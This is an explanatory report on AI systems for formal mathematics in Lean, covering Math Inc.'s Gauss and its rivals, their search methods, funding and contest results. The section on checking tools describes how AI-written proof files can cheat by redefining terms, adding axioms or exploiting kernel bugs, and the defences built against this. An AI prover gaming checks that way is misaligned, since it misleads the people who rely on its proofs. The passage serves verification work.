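# Math Inc. and its competitors in AI for formal mathematics

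## What are Math Inc. and its competitors trying to build?

AI systems for formal mathematics write proofs that a computer can check. Nearly everyone in the field uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, to write them. Three start-ups work on little else: Math Inc. (whose system is called Gauss), Harmonic (Aristotle) and Axiom Math (AxiomProver). Three much larger companies do it alongside other research: Google DeepMind (AlphaProof), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek (DeepSeek-Prover) and ByteDance (Seed-Prover), the Chinese company behind TikTok. All six depend on free software from the Lean Focused Research Organization, or Lean FRO, a non-profit that develops the language. The groups differ more in what they want the proofs for than in their technology.

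### Lean, its kernel and its library

A formal proof includes every step, even those that an ordinary published proof leaves for a trained reader to fill in. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes it as a proof that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that software has to do the checking, and until recently producing a formal proof also took people a great deal of work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on packing spheres in three dimensions, took about 20 work-years and is about 500,000 lines long.

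Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft, and persuaded the company to make it open source. Dan Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, starts beginners on this theorem:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The part between the colon and `:=` is the statement. The proof belongs after `by`, but here there is only `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts for any missing proof. Lean compiles the file and prints a warning. If you replace `sorry` with `rfl`, which means roughly "both sides are the same by definition", the theorem has a real proof.

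A small core program called the kernel decides this by accepting or rejecting every proof. Lean is based on type theory, in which a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the object's type and compares it with the statement. People usually write short commands, called tactics, which Lean turns into the object. This suits AI well because nobody has to trust the author of a proof. Bugs in a tactic and errors by an AI do no harm as long as the kernel is sound and checks the finished object.

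Most proofs build on earlier results. In 2017 Mario Carneiro, then a graduate student, and Johannes Hölzl started Mathlib, the community's shared library of mathematics, from parts of Lean's core library. According to Hales, it has nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors. Someone who needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite it from Mathlib. Human experts review additions to the library, and this review matters even more for definitions than for proofs.

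### What the kernel cannot check

In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero. The result has to be a natural number again, there are no negative ones, and so by convention 2 − 5 equals 0. Now take a fact that nobody would think twice about on paper, that subtracting 1 and adding it back changes nothing:

```
theorem down_and_up (n : ℕ) : (n - 1) + 1 = n := by
  sorry
```

At n = 0, the left side is (0 − 1) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1 and the right side is 0, so the statement is false, even though it compiles. It is easy to fix by assuming that n is at least 1 or by working with the integers, but the translator has to notice the problem.

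This error is at least noticeable, since nobody will ever manage to replace the `sorry`. The opposite error, which makes a statement too easy to prove, is harder to notice. On paper, no two natural numbers with a < b satisfy a − b = 0, but in Lean 2 and 5 do, and the kernel will accept a very short proof that such numbers exist. A slip like that deep inside a definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and the AI then gets credit for proving something nobody asked for. Statement fidelity is the question of whether the Lean statement matches what the mathematician meant. The kernel can't check this because it has no access to the mathematician's intent.

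Even a famous theorem can be stated wrongly in Lean. A two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who reads Lean spots this quickly, but errors in longer statements are harder to spot. In 2026 Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. Its statement relies on around 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions outside Mathlib. These include most of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases that fit into no family, and *…and the proof is checked in Lean* reports meeting nobody who claimed to have checked those carefully. According to the post, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This argument has some force, because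 a random slip in a definition will often make a theorem false, as with n − 1 above, and then no proof exists. But it is much weaker against slips that make the theorem easier to prove.

Lean code released with a paper does not always prove the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with such code, and in about 38 of those cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the accompanying Lean theorem is a corollary from partway through the paper.

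### Provers and autoformalization agents

A formal prover starts from a statement in Lean and searches for a proof that the kernel accepts. An autoformalization agent starts from ordinary mathematical text, such as a paper or a textbook chapter, and has to write the definitions and statements as well as the proofs. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* treats translating statements and finding proofs as separate tasks. Only the proofs can be checked automatically. The two kinds of system overlap a good deal, because an agent that formalizes a whole paper needs a capable prover inside it. The main difference is how much of the work a human does before the system takes over.

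The case for taking on the harder task goes back to Szegedy (2019), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*. Christian Szegedy, a deep-learning researcher, wanted a machine with general reasoning ability and thought mathematics was the place to get it, since all reasoning from precise premises is mathematical in the end. A machine that saw only formal mathematics would run into three problems:

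1. It would need a wide range of formal statements to train and test on, and people had formalized only a minuscule part of mathematics.
2. It would develop its own web of definitions and drift into an alien mathematics that humans could hardly decipher.
3. Every new field of application would need experts to formalize it by hand first.

A machine could explore mathematics by itself if it had a good measure of which theorems are interesting, but Szegedy knew of no such measure. That leaves the human literature to learn from, and since nearly all of it is in natural language, the machine must learn to process natural language.

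Reading and proving would then improve each other, because a better prover fills larger gaps in informal arguments and a better translator supplies more statements to practice on. Szegedy also listed ways this loop could fail. The first translator might be too weak to start it, or might produce so many unprovable statements that progress stalls, or might master one field and never move on to another. The worst case is a lax filter on translations, which lets the system train on its own mistranslations and make them worse each round. Kernel checks alone will not prevent this form of the statement-fidelity problem.

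Szegedy expected that a superhuman mathematician would lead to machines that surpass humans in general reasoning within a decade. Autoformalization is a practical reality as of 2026, according to Hales, but events partly reversed the order in Szegedy's paper. An internal Claude model at Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in the summer of 2026, as Asher (2026) recounts in *Formalize everything, now!*. Claude is a general-purpose model, so in this case at least, broad ability with language and code did not depend on first building a specialized mathematician.

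### Math Inc.

Math Inc. is built on an argument very close to Szegedy's. Its vision statement, *A new dawn*, names the goal as "verified superintelligence". When the kernel accepts a proof, that gives a clear reward signal for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from a score, so all of mathematics becomes a training environment. The company estimates that Mathlib is equivalent to fifty textbooks and wants a library a hundred times larger. It plans for its agents to pursue two objectives, expansion (new results) and compression (new definitions that unify old ones). It proposes to measure a result's significance by its connections and influence within the library.

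This last idea is an attempt at the measure of interest that Szegedy could not find. It may not be a good measure, because a dull lemma about rearranging sums can have thousands of descendants, while a beautiful theorem at the edge of a field may have none for decades.

In the statement, the company also promises verified software, verified science and eventually superintelligence "aligned by default". The reasoning here is thin. The company says it will demand both verification, which is adherence to a formal specification, and validation, which is conformance to what the task informally required. Lean supplies the first, but there is no kernel for the second, and the informal requirement for a superintelligence is much harder to write down than n − 1 + 1 = n.

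In Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*, Auguste Poiroux, a doctoral student in Lausanne who helped launch Math Inc. in late summer 2025, describes the more modest aim of automatically translating a paper or book into Lean and checking it at once. Jesse Han is the chief executive, according to Dahme's essay for the venture firm Hack VC, *Why We Invested in Math Inc*. Han worked on early neural theorem provers at OpenAI and earned his doctorate under Hales. As recently as 2025, he appeared in *The infrastructure for the singularity* (Han, 2025) as founder and chief executive of a different company, Morph Labs.

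The other prominent figure is Jared Duker Lichtman, a number theorist at Stanford. In September 2026 he launched the Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code. According to Asher, Lichtman estimates that this would take on the order of 10 billion lines of Lean. That is about 4,000 times the present size of Mathlib, and far beyond the hundredfold growth in the company's own statement. Some members of the Lean community object to the pace. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) sympathize with the goal but are deeply concerned by calls to formalize everything as fast as possible. They think doing so would more likely cause lasting damage than good.

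Szegedy was at Morph Labs when he gave the interview TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*, but AletheAI's undated *Leadership* page now lists him as co-founder and chief executive, with the physicist Michael Douglas as chief scientist. Like Math Inc., AletheAI plans to build libraries of machine-verified mathematics, so Szegedy appears to be competing with a firm whose goals his paper largely anticipated.

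Math Inc. has received some public funding. In its March 2026 statement on sphere packing, Math, Inc. (2026) thanked the Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) program of DARPA, the US military's research agency, for its support. In slides at the Topos Institute (2026), the program's head listed Math Inc., Harmonic, Axiom and another start-up, Logical Intelligence, among the signs of progress in 2025. The first remaining challenge in those slides is statement fidelity, or whether the formalization is the same as the original.

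The private funding is harder to establish. VCBacked's *Math*, an entry in a start-up database, lists a total of $15 million, from a seed round in March 2026 with Torch Capital, Robot Ventures and Chapter One, but I would not rely on that figure.

 The entry leaves out Hack VC, which invested as well, so the true total may be higher.

The investors are mostly interested in software. Electric Sheep's *Autoformalization is Required for Sovereignty*, which Han and Lichtman co-wrote with the investor Tarun Chitra, argues that AI will write more code than people can audit. It also argues that a proof that a program meets its specification is the same kind of object as a proof in mathematics, so a company that can formalize mathematics at scale can also verify software at scale. Dahme adds that Math Inc. already has early contract work with DARPA. Both essays are sales documents, and one of their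 claims is now out of date. Chitra, Han and Lichtman wrote that competitors were chasing contest benchmarks while nobody else was building for industrial scale. Within months, Anthropic had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and Axiom had formalized the classification of finite simple groups.

### Harmonic and Axiom

Vlad Tenev, who also founded the brokerage Robinhood, and Tudor Achim started Harmonic in 2023. They describe their goal as "mathematical superintelligence", and Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About...* gives a second aim, the verification of all safety-critical software. Harmonic distinguishes itself by promising users answers free of hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that language models produce. A user types a problem in ordinary language, Harmonic's system Aristotle translates it into formal mathematics, and the answer comes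 back with a proof that Lean has checked. The check rules out false steps in the proof, but Aristotle could still mistranslate the problem and give a correct proof for a different one.

Harmonic appears to have raised more than Math Inc. Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, says Harmonic raised $75 million in September 2024 at a valuation of $325 million, and had raised $175 million in total after its next round. Asher reports another $120 million in 2025, which brings the total to about $295 million.

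Axiom became publicly known most recently and has the simplest goal. Its founder, Carina Hong (2025), wrote in *Axiom Math*, a recruiting post to the Lean community that July, that "AI for mathematics is our one and only focus and priority." The company had about ten people at the time. Hong had left a joint law and doctoral program at Stanford to start it, and the number theorist Ken Ono later joined as founding mathematician. Axiom wants to build an "AI mathematician" that solves hard problems and produces detailed proofs to validate its own work. It also aims to produce verified code, which is more likely to bring in income than the mathematics.

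Axiom came out of stealth in October 2025 with $64 million at a valuation of $300 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025). Accounts of the next round differ. Asher reports $200 million in March 2026, and YesPress gives the same amount and adds a valuation of $1.6 billion. Sacra's *Axiom Math* profile reports more than $100 million in February at a valuation of $1.5 billion, with no revenue so far. These are probably an early and a late report of the same round, as both name Menlo Ventures as the lead investor. Either valuation is about five times the one from October.

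### DeepMind, DeepSeek and ByteDance

For the three larger companies, theorem proving is one line of research among many and has no funding rounds of its own. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. AlphaProof is one of a long series of DeepMind systems that learn by trial and error in settings with a clear score, the best known of which is Go. DeepMind also maintains public collections of Lean material, including one of formal statements of open conjectures and another, *Formal Papers*, of AI-made formalizations of research papers. *Formal Papers* carries a warning that humans still need to verify whether the statements are faithful to their sources.

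Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from the hedge fund High-Flyer, and the laboratory is best known for general-purpose models whose weights anyone can download. ByteDance develops Seed-Prover in Seed, its AI research division. Neither company needs to sell proofs to benefit from a prover. Laboratories that train reasoning models constantly need graded reasoning, and a Lean proof is one of the few long pieces of reasoning that a machine can grade with near certainty. OpenAI and Anthropic have the same need and now produce large amounts of Lean with general-purpose models. A start-up that sells only formal mathematics has to compete with these companies, which produce it as a by-product of other work.

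### The Lean FRO and the tools for checking

The Lean FRO is a focused research organization, a non-profit that concentrates on one technical goal. It develops the Lean language, its kernel and the tools around them, and does not compete with Math Inc. or its rivals. Mathlib has its own community of maintainers. De Moura is the FRO's chief architect and also a vice president at Amazon Web Services (Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*). Every group in the field relies on the Lean kernel, so a serious flaw in it would put all of their results in doubt.

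AI-written proofs also created a new problem for the toolmakers. A Lean file can cheat without any flaw in the kernel. It can quietly redefine a term that appears in the theorem, or add an axiom that amounts to the conclusion. In a file of a hundred lines a reader would catch this, but in one of several million nobody would. The comparator exists for such cases. It works from two pieces of code:

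1. A person writes a short challenge file with the intended statement, any definitions it needs, and `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. The AI supplies a solution with the same theorem and a complete proof.
3. The comparator checks that the statement, and every definition beneath it, is identical in both.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones, and no `sorry`.
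5. The kernel then checks the proof afresh.

A human reader can now skip the solution and study only the challenge file and the definitions it imports. For Fermat's Last Theorem, this leaves far less to read. According to Asher, humans wrote only the one-line statement, and the comparator needed 15 hours and up to 300 gigabytes of memory to check about 13 million lines of proof. The reduction is smaller for the classification of finite simple groups, because those 5,600 lines of definitions are part of what the statement means. If the challenge file contains the mistake about n − 1, the comparator will require the solution to prove the mistaken statement.

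Lean's kernel can also have bugs. Lean's developers have long advised users to export important proofs and run them through independent checkers such as nanoda and lean4lean, reasoning that two separately written programs are unlikely to share a bug. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that this worked well for years, with very few serious bugs. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, which led to a short spike of discoveries in both Lean's kernel and the other checkers. Some people began to worry that an AI agent told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

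The developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, and a public comparison site, the Lean Kernel Arena, now lists 36. They also simplified Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write. Breitner contributed con-leche, a checker that is itself formally verified, so its reliability rests on a proof about the program as well as on a record of few bugs. Con-leche was brand new when Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and mathematicians used it, among other tools, to check the proof.

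## How do Gauss and the other systems find proofs?

The sum of the first n odd numbers is n². For n = 4, for example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. This theorem is far too easy to test any of the systems, but its proof has enough parts to show how they differ. In Lean the statement looks like this:

```
theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  sorry
```

`Finset.range n` is the set of numbers 0, 1, …, n − 1, so 2i + 1 runs through 1, 3, 5 and so on. The usual proof is by induction. In the base case, n = 0, an empty sum equals 0². In the inductive step you assume the theorem for some k and prove it for k + 1. The sum gains one more odd number, 2k + 1, and k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)². These lines replace the `sorry`:

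```
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ k ih =>
    rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]
    ring
```

The tactic `induction` splits the goal into a base case and an inductive step, and `simp` proves the base case by simplifying it. In the inductive step, `rw` splits off the last term of the sum and then replaces the rest with k², using the assumption `ih`. Finally, `ring` does the algebra. A real problem is harder because nobody knows in advance which tactics to use, or which Mathlib theorem is needed in place of `Finset.sum_range_succ`.

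### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats proving as a one-player game. The position is the list of hypotheses and goals that Lean displays, and a move is a tactic. The player loses one point per move, so shorter proofs score higher. The game ends when Lean verifies a complete proof or the allotted computation runs out.

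When a tactic splits the goal, only the longest branch counts toward the position's value. After `induction` in the example, the base case needs one more tactic and the inductive step needs two, so that position is worth −2. The starting position is worth −3, although the whole proof has four tactics. This rule rewards splits into parts of similar difficulty.

A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads the position, suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. The search uses it in a loop:

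1. Starting from the theorem, follow the most promising tactics to a position not yet explored.
2. Sample new tactics from the network, run them in Lean and discard those that fail.
3. Estimate how far the new position is from a proof, and update the estimates along the path that led there.

In step 1, the search picks the tactic with the highest value of

```
Q + c · π · √N / (m + 1)
```

Here Q is larger when fewer steps seem to remain, and π reflects the probability the network assigns to the tactic. N counts visits to all tactics at this position, m counts visits to this tactic, and c sets how much the search explores. The search gradually shifts from tactics it has tried often without success to ones it has barely tried.

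When a goal has split, the search replaces Q with 1 − Q, so it favors the unproved part that looks hardest. In the example, it would probably try the inductive step before the base case. This order makes sense because the proof needs both parts, and work on the easy one is wasted if the hard one fails.

The network first learned from code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Mathlib proofs. Reinforcement learning came next and needed far more problems than people had formalized, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about 1 million problems into roughly 80 million Lean statements, many of which were wrong. Given one attempt at each of 50 representative Olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right.

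Suppose the translation in the example has 2i − 1 instead of 2i + 1. Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so for n = 2 the sum is 0 + 1 = 1, and the theorem is false. AlphaProof can still learn from this statement, because its training system randomly assigns each attempt to either prove or disprove it, and the network learns from verified successes of both kinds. This removes much of the danger in Szegedy's worst case, where a system trains on its own mistranslations, because they may waste computing time but the prover doesn't learn false mathematics from them.

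For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again at test time. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including simplifications, generalizations and possible lemmas, and a copy of the prover trains on them along with the original. For the problem about odd numbers, variants might include the case n = 5 or a sum that starts at a later odd number. This process took two to three days for each of the three problems that AlphaProof solved at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

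### Aristotle

Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) describes a similar search with a much larger model, which has over 200 billion parameters in its Olympiad version. The model reasons in words before choosing a move, and one move can contain several tactics. If two routes lead to essentially the same position, the search merges them, which turns the tree into a graph and gives Monte Carlo graph search its name.

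The main addition is an informal reasoner that works above the search. On the odd numbers it would go roughly like this:

1. A language model writes an ordinary proof, such as the induction argument above.
2. It reorganizes the proof into lemmas with very short proofs. One might be that k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)².
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean and corrects them using Lean's error messages.
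4. The search tries to prove the lemmas, and then the theorem with their help.
5. If the theorem is still open, the model gets the list back with each lemma marked as proved or unproved, and revises it.

The informal proof can contain errors, such as the confusion in one Olympiad solution between sequences that always decrease and sequences that decrease at some point. Aristotle repaired that error during formalization and kept the main idea.

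Like AlphaProof, Aristotle trains at test time, but it trains on its own attempts at the problem and its lemmas rather than on invented variants. It has a separate solver for plane geometry, Yuclid, which works outside Lean. Yuclid checks numerically which geometric rules could apply to a diagram, then combines those rules with algebra on lengths and angles until it reaches the conclusion.

Aristotle has changed since that paper, so the 2025 description may well be out of date. *Positivity and negativity for h-bases for n* (October 2026), a number theory paper, calls it a "formal reasoning agent". Two of the paper's three authors used it to find and verify the first proofs of some of the results. The third, M. B. Nathanson, questioned it through a chat interface until he understood the arguments, then wrote new proofs for the paper.

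### DeepSeek-Prover and Seed-Prover

AlphaProof and Aristotle build a proof step by step. The Chinese systems have a language model write much longer stretches before Lean checks them.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from 2025, uses what *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) calls a dual-model pipeline. A large general-purpose model plans the proof in words and writes a Lean skeleton with the hard parts left out. For the odd numbers, the skeleton might be:

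```
  induction n with
  | zero => sorry
  | succ k ih =>
    have h1 : ∑ i ∈ Finset.range (k + 1), (2 * i + 1)
        = k ^ 2 + (2 * k + 1) := by sorry
    have h2 : k ^ 2 + (2 * k + 1) = (k + 1) ^ 2 := by sorry
    rw [h1, h2]
```

A smaller prover then tries to fill in each `sorry` separately. Here it would need `simp` for the base case, the earlier `rw` for `h1` and `ring` for `h2`. Once it has filled every gap, the pipeline joins the pieces into a complete proof and pairs it with the large model's natural-language plan. These pairs and the subgoals become training data for the final prover, which improves further through reinforcement learning and writes whole proofs itself.

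A skeleton can compile even if one of its gaps is impossible to fill, and the smaller model can then use its whole budget searching for a proof that doesn't exist.

ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) makes lemmas the basic unit. The algebra in `h2` would stand on its own, before the main theorem:

```
lemma next_square (k : ℕ) :
    k ^ 2 + (2 * k + 1) = (k + 1) ^ 2 := by
  ring
```

Once Lean accepts this lemma, other attempts can use it even if the rest of this one fails. The model improves the rest of the proof using Lean's error messages. If it writes `rw [ih]` without first splitting off the last term, Lean reports that the sum up to k does not occur in the goal, and the model tries again.

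Harmonic considers this the most fundamental difference between Seed-Prover and its own system. Neither approach has clearly won. According to the *Aristotle* paper, the two approaches had traded the lead on theorem-proving benchmarks for two years.

Seed-Prover 1.5 followed in December 2025. It was trained to use tools, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). It also checks for gaps in a proof skeleton that are impossible to fill. One prompt in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) has a language model look for a proof or a counterexample for each lemma separately, in ordinary language. The prompt lists "junk values", the defaults that Lean returns where ordinary mathematics leaves something undefined.

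DeepSeek's later Math-V2 writes proofs in ordinary language, with no kernel to check them, so it is not a successor in the same sense. SQ Magazine reports that it relies on "self-verifiable reasoning", in which a model judges the proofs.

### AxiomProver

Elaborate search may matter less as language models improve. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., 2026) reports that a basic agent that alternated between writing Lean and checking it matched a more complex agent's successes on one set of open problems, though at a higher cost on the hardest. AxiomProver and Gauss are also agents, but they are much harder to describe than the provers above.

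*AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, Axiom's notes to its contest proofs, describes the system as an "autonomous multi-agent ensemble theorem prover". ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale* (2025) says that Axiom takes existing foundation models, trains them further with reinforcement learning on Lean, and repeatedly splits goals into smaller ones. This second-hand summary doesn't explain how the agents divide the work. In an induction proof about the odd numbers, one agent might prove the base case and another the inductive step, but that is a guess.

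AxiomProver's inputs and outputs are clearer. In an appendix to *A quadratic form generalization of rational dinv* (2026), Kenny Lau lists three input files: a draft of the paper, an instruction to prove one of its theorems, and the version of Lean to use. AxiomProver returned `problem.lean`, which contains the statement and its definitions, and `solution.lean`, which contains the proof. Axiom's free checking service, AXLE, confirms that the solution proves the stated problem without changing a definition, much as the comparator does.

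A system does not always need a draft paper to find a proof. For the main theorem of *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), AxiomProver received only the statement in ordinary language. Its solution has about 3,500 lines, more than 1,000 of which prove part of the von Staudt–Clausen theorem, a classical result that a human author would cite. The argument was not much like the paper's.

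Some of Axiom's work is more autonomous than the rest. For the classification of finite simple groups, the company's engineers and mathematicians directed swarms of dozens of agents for 24 days, according to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

### Gauss and Open Gauss

The best description of how Gauss works comes from a forum. In September 2025 Math Inc. announced a formalization of the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes there are up to a given size and bounds the error. Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, answered questions about it from Lean users. His answers give this routine:

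1. People write a blueprint in ordinary mathematical language, in very small steps.
2. Gauss translates the steps into Lean and tries to prove them, mostly working upward from the most basic lemmas.
3. When it fails, it returns an analysis. The translation may be wrong, the step may be too big, or the blueprint itself may contain an error.
4. People revise the blueprint, often by adding intermediate lemmas, and check the critical Lean statements by hand.

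If Gauss got stuck on the inductive step for the odd numbers, a mathematician might add k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)² to the blueprint as a separate lemma. This gives Gauss a lot of help. Adam Topaz, one of the Lean users in the thread, said that most of the blueprint's lemmas would be left implicit in an ordinary proof.

Working upward also lets early mistakes spread. Jason Rute, another participant, gave the example of a proof that needs 1/2 < 1. If the agent states this for natural numbers, Lean rounds the division down, so 1/2 equals 0. The lemma is true and easy to prove, but useless later. Poiroux replied that such mistakes had happened a few times. Gauss sometimes skipped the bad lemmas and sometimes used them, and people had to step in.

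By February 2026 Gauss could take on larger pieces. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team formalizing this result had written a blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean. Gauss then finished the proof in five days. One missing part required moving a path of integration that touches the edge of the region where the functions are defined, and the team had not yet formalized an argument for that. *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) points out that Gauss built on almost two years of planning and creative work by people.

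The work on dimension 24 is better evidence that Gauss can work independently. Gauss received only the published paper, and Math, Inc. reports that Gauss searched the literature by itself when necessary and finished in two weeks. However, the two proofs use similar techniques, so the work on dimension 8 may have helped.

None of this explains what happens inside Gauss. Rute noted in 2025 that it was unclear whether Math Inc. had even trained a model, since Gauss could be a large system of agents built on existing models. Someone who went to the company's talk at MIT the same month found it "very light on technical details".

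Open Gauss is a separate tool with public code that Math Inc. released around March 2026. A user opens a Lean project and types a command such as `/prove` or `/autoformalize`. Open Gauss then starts a session of Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, with Lean's tools already connected. Several sessions can run at once, and `/swarm` lists them.

According to Math, Inc.'s *Open Gauss* page, the tool's proving behavior comes from lean4-skills, a set of workflows from Cameron Freer's public repository, and the tool itself started as a copy of another group's agent software. A general-purpose model would prove the theorem about odd numbers using this tool. Open Gauss makes such models easier to use for Lean, but it is not an open version of the system that formalized sphere packing.

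### What separates the systems

| System | Input | Output | Training | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Lean statement | One proof | Reinforcement learning on about 80 million statements | Method |
| Aristotle | Lean statement or ordinary language | Proof with lemmas | Reinforcement learning, with more at test time | 2025 method, online access, geometry code |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Lean statement | One proof | Solved subgoals, then reinforcement learning | Method and weights |
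| Seed-Prover | Lean statement | Proof with lemmas | Reinforcement learning, with tool use in version 1.5 | Method |
| AxiomProver | Statement or paper | Statement and proof, or a library | Few details known | Proofs and checking service |
| Gauss | Blueprint or paper | Large formalization | Unknown | Proofs; Open Gauss is separate |

The biggest practical difference between the systems is the input they need. AlphaProof can't start until someone has written a Lean statement, which for a research paper may require formalizing a whole theory's worth of definitions. Gauss and AxiomProver can do that work, but they then also make the decisions most likely to change the meaning of the original statement. Their output can also be larger. Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, from November 2026, presents an entire reference work on algebraic geometry as a library that other proofs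 can import.

Math Inc. has published no technical account of Gauss. Axiom does not appear to have published one of AxiomProver either, although its *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) promised a technical report in January. Anyone with enough computing power can check the Lean files, but it is hard to tell how much people helped, what a run cost, or how often the systems failed on other papers.

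Others cannot always repeat a published method. AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning took as much computing as one of Google's AI chips can do in about 80,000 days, and translating the problems took about 100,000 days more. Hubert and colleagues concede that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups. Of the six companies, only DeepSeek lets people download its Lean prover and run it themselves.

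Meta offers the open alternative for translating whole books. *AutoformBot* (2026) describes thousands of language-model agents that translate textbooks into Lean. A scheduler tracks which results depend on which, and the agents' work is combined through version control. Meta released the code and the resulting library, which covers 26 textbooks.

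## What do contests, benchmarks and solved open problems show?

A contest gives every system the same new problems at about the same time, but headline scores often leave out the conditions. One that matters a lot is who wrote the Lean statement. Problem A2 of the 2025 Putnam exam, a contest for North American undergraduates, asks for the largest a and the smallest b such that

```
a · x(π − x) ≤ sin x ≤ b · x(π − x)
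```

for all x from 0 to π. The answer is a = 1/π and b = 4/π². A Lean theorem has to be a definite claim, so somebody must supply these values before the proof can start. If a person types them in, the system only has to prove that they are right, while the students also had to find them.

### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems, worth seven points each, and 4.5 hours on each of two days to solve them. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof and its geometry solver, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six, enough for a silver medal. People first translated the problems by hand. One solution took minutes and the others up to three days, according to DeepMind's account, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

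In 2025 several systems solved five problems, but none of them solved the sixth. Harmonic's staff wrote the Lean statements for Aristotle by hand. When a problem asked for an unknown value, a language model with programming tools first proposed candidates. The main text of *Aristotle* gives no running time or cost. *Seed-Prover* reports that ByteDance also had human experts translate the problems into Lean. Its system finished four problems within the official window and a fifth afterwards. The later version 1.5 solved the same five with about 20 days of computing on one Nvidia H20 chip per problem, but Problem 1 took 16.5 hours.

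Google and OpenAI reached the same score, 35 of 42 points, without Lean. Google's Gemini Deep Think worked entirely in ordinary language and kept to the 4.5-hour limit, according to The Express Tribune. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered and that the IMO certified its result. Three former IMO medalists graded OpenAI's answers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models From Google, OpenAI Win Gold At International Math Olympiad*. So people had to write the statements for the formal systems and read the proofs from the general-purpose models.

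The Chinese social media company RedNote, also called Xiaohongshu, scored 42 of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with its model dots-note-3.0, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). Huawei also announced a perfect score, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 students had perfect scores, according to GMA Network, which also quotes RedNote as citing the IMO's official judging process.

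AxiomProver solved all six problems in Lean, from statements that Axiom had written. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) then gave the same statements to OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol. Their program, built at Meta, runs a simple loop in which the model edits a Lean file, gets the errors back, and continues until a checker accepts the proof or the budget runs out. It solved all six for about $8 each. The model was older than the problems and had no web search, so it could not have looked up the solutions. Axiom has not reported its own cost, but a start-up can't expect to charge much for proofs that a general-purpose model can produce for about $8 each.

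### Putnam 2025

The Putnam exam has twelve problems in two three-hour halves. In December 2025 the best student scored 110 of 120 and the median score was 2. An official proctor sent Axiom the problems as each half began. According to Axiom Math, AxiomProver had solved eight problems when the exam ended and solved the other four (A5, A6, B4 and B6) over the following days. Some early posts gave the count as nine, perhaps because they included a proof that arrived soon after the exam.

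The running times in Axiom Math's notes are hard to interpret. The notes list 354 minutes for B5, which counts among the eight, although the second half, which included B5, lasted only 180 minutes. They list 112 minutes for B4, which came late. These can't be elapsed times since the proctor sent the problems. They may add up the work of agents running in parallel, or leave out failed attempts.

ByteDance solved eleven problems within nine hours, with a limit of 40 chip-days of computation per problem, according to *Seed-Prover 1.5*. Reaching that limit on one problem in nine hours would take more than 100 chips. DeepSeek's best-known Putnam result came from Math-V2, which doesn't use Lean and got a near-perfect score on the 2024 exam.

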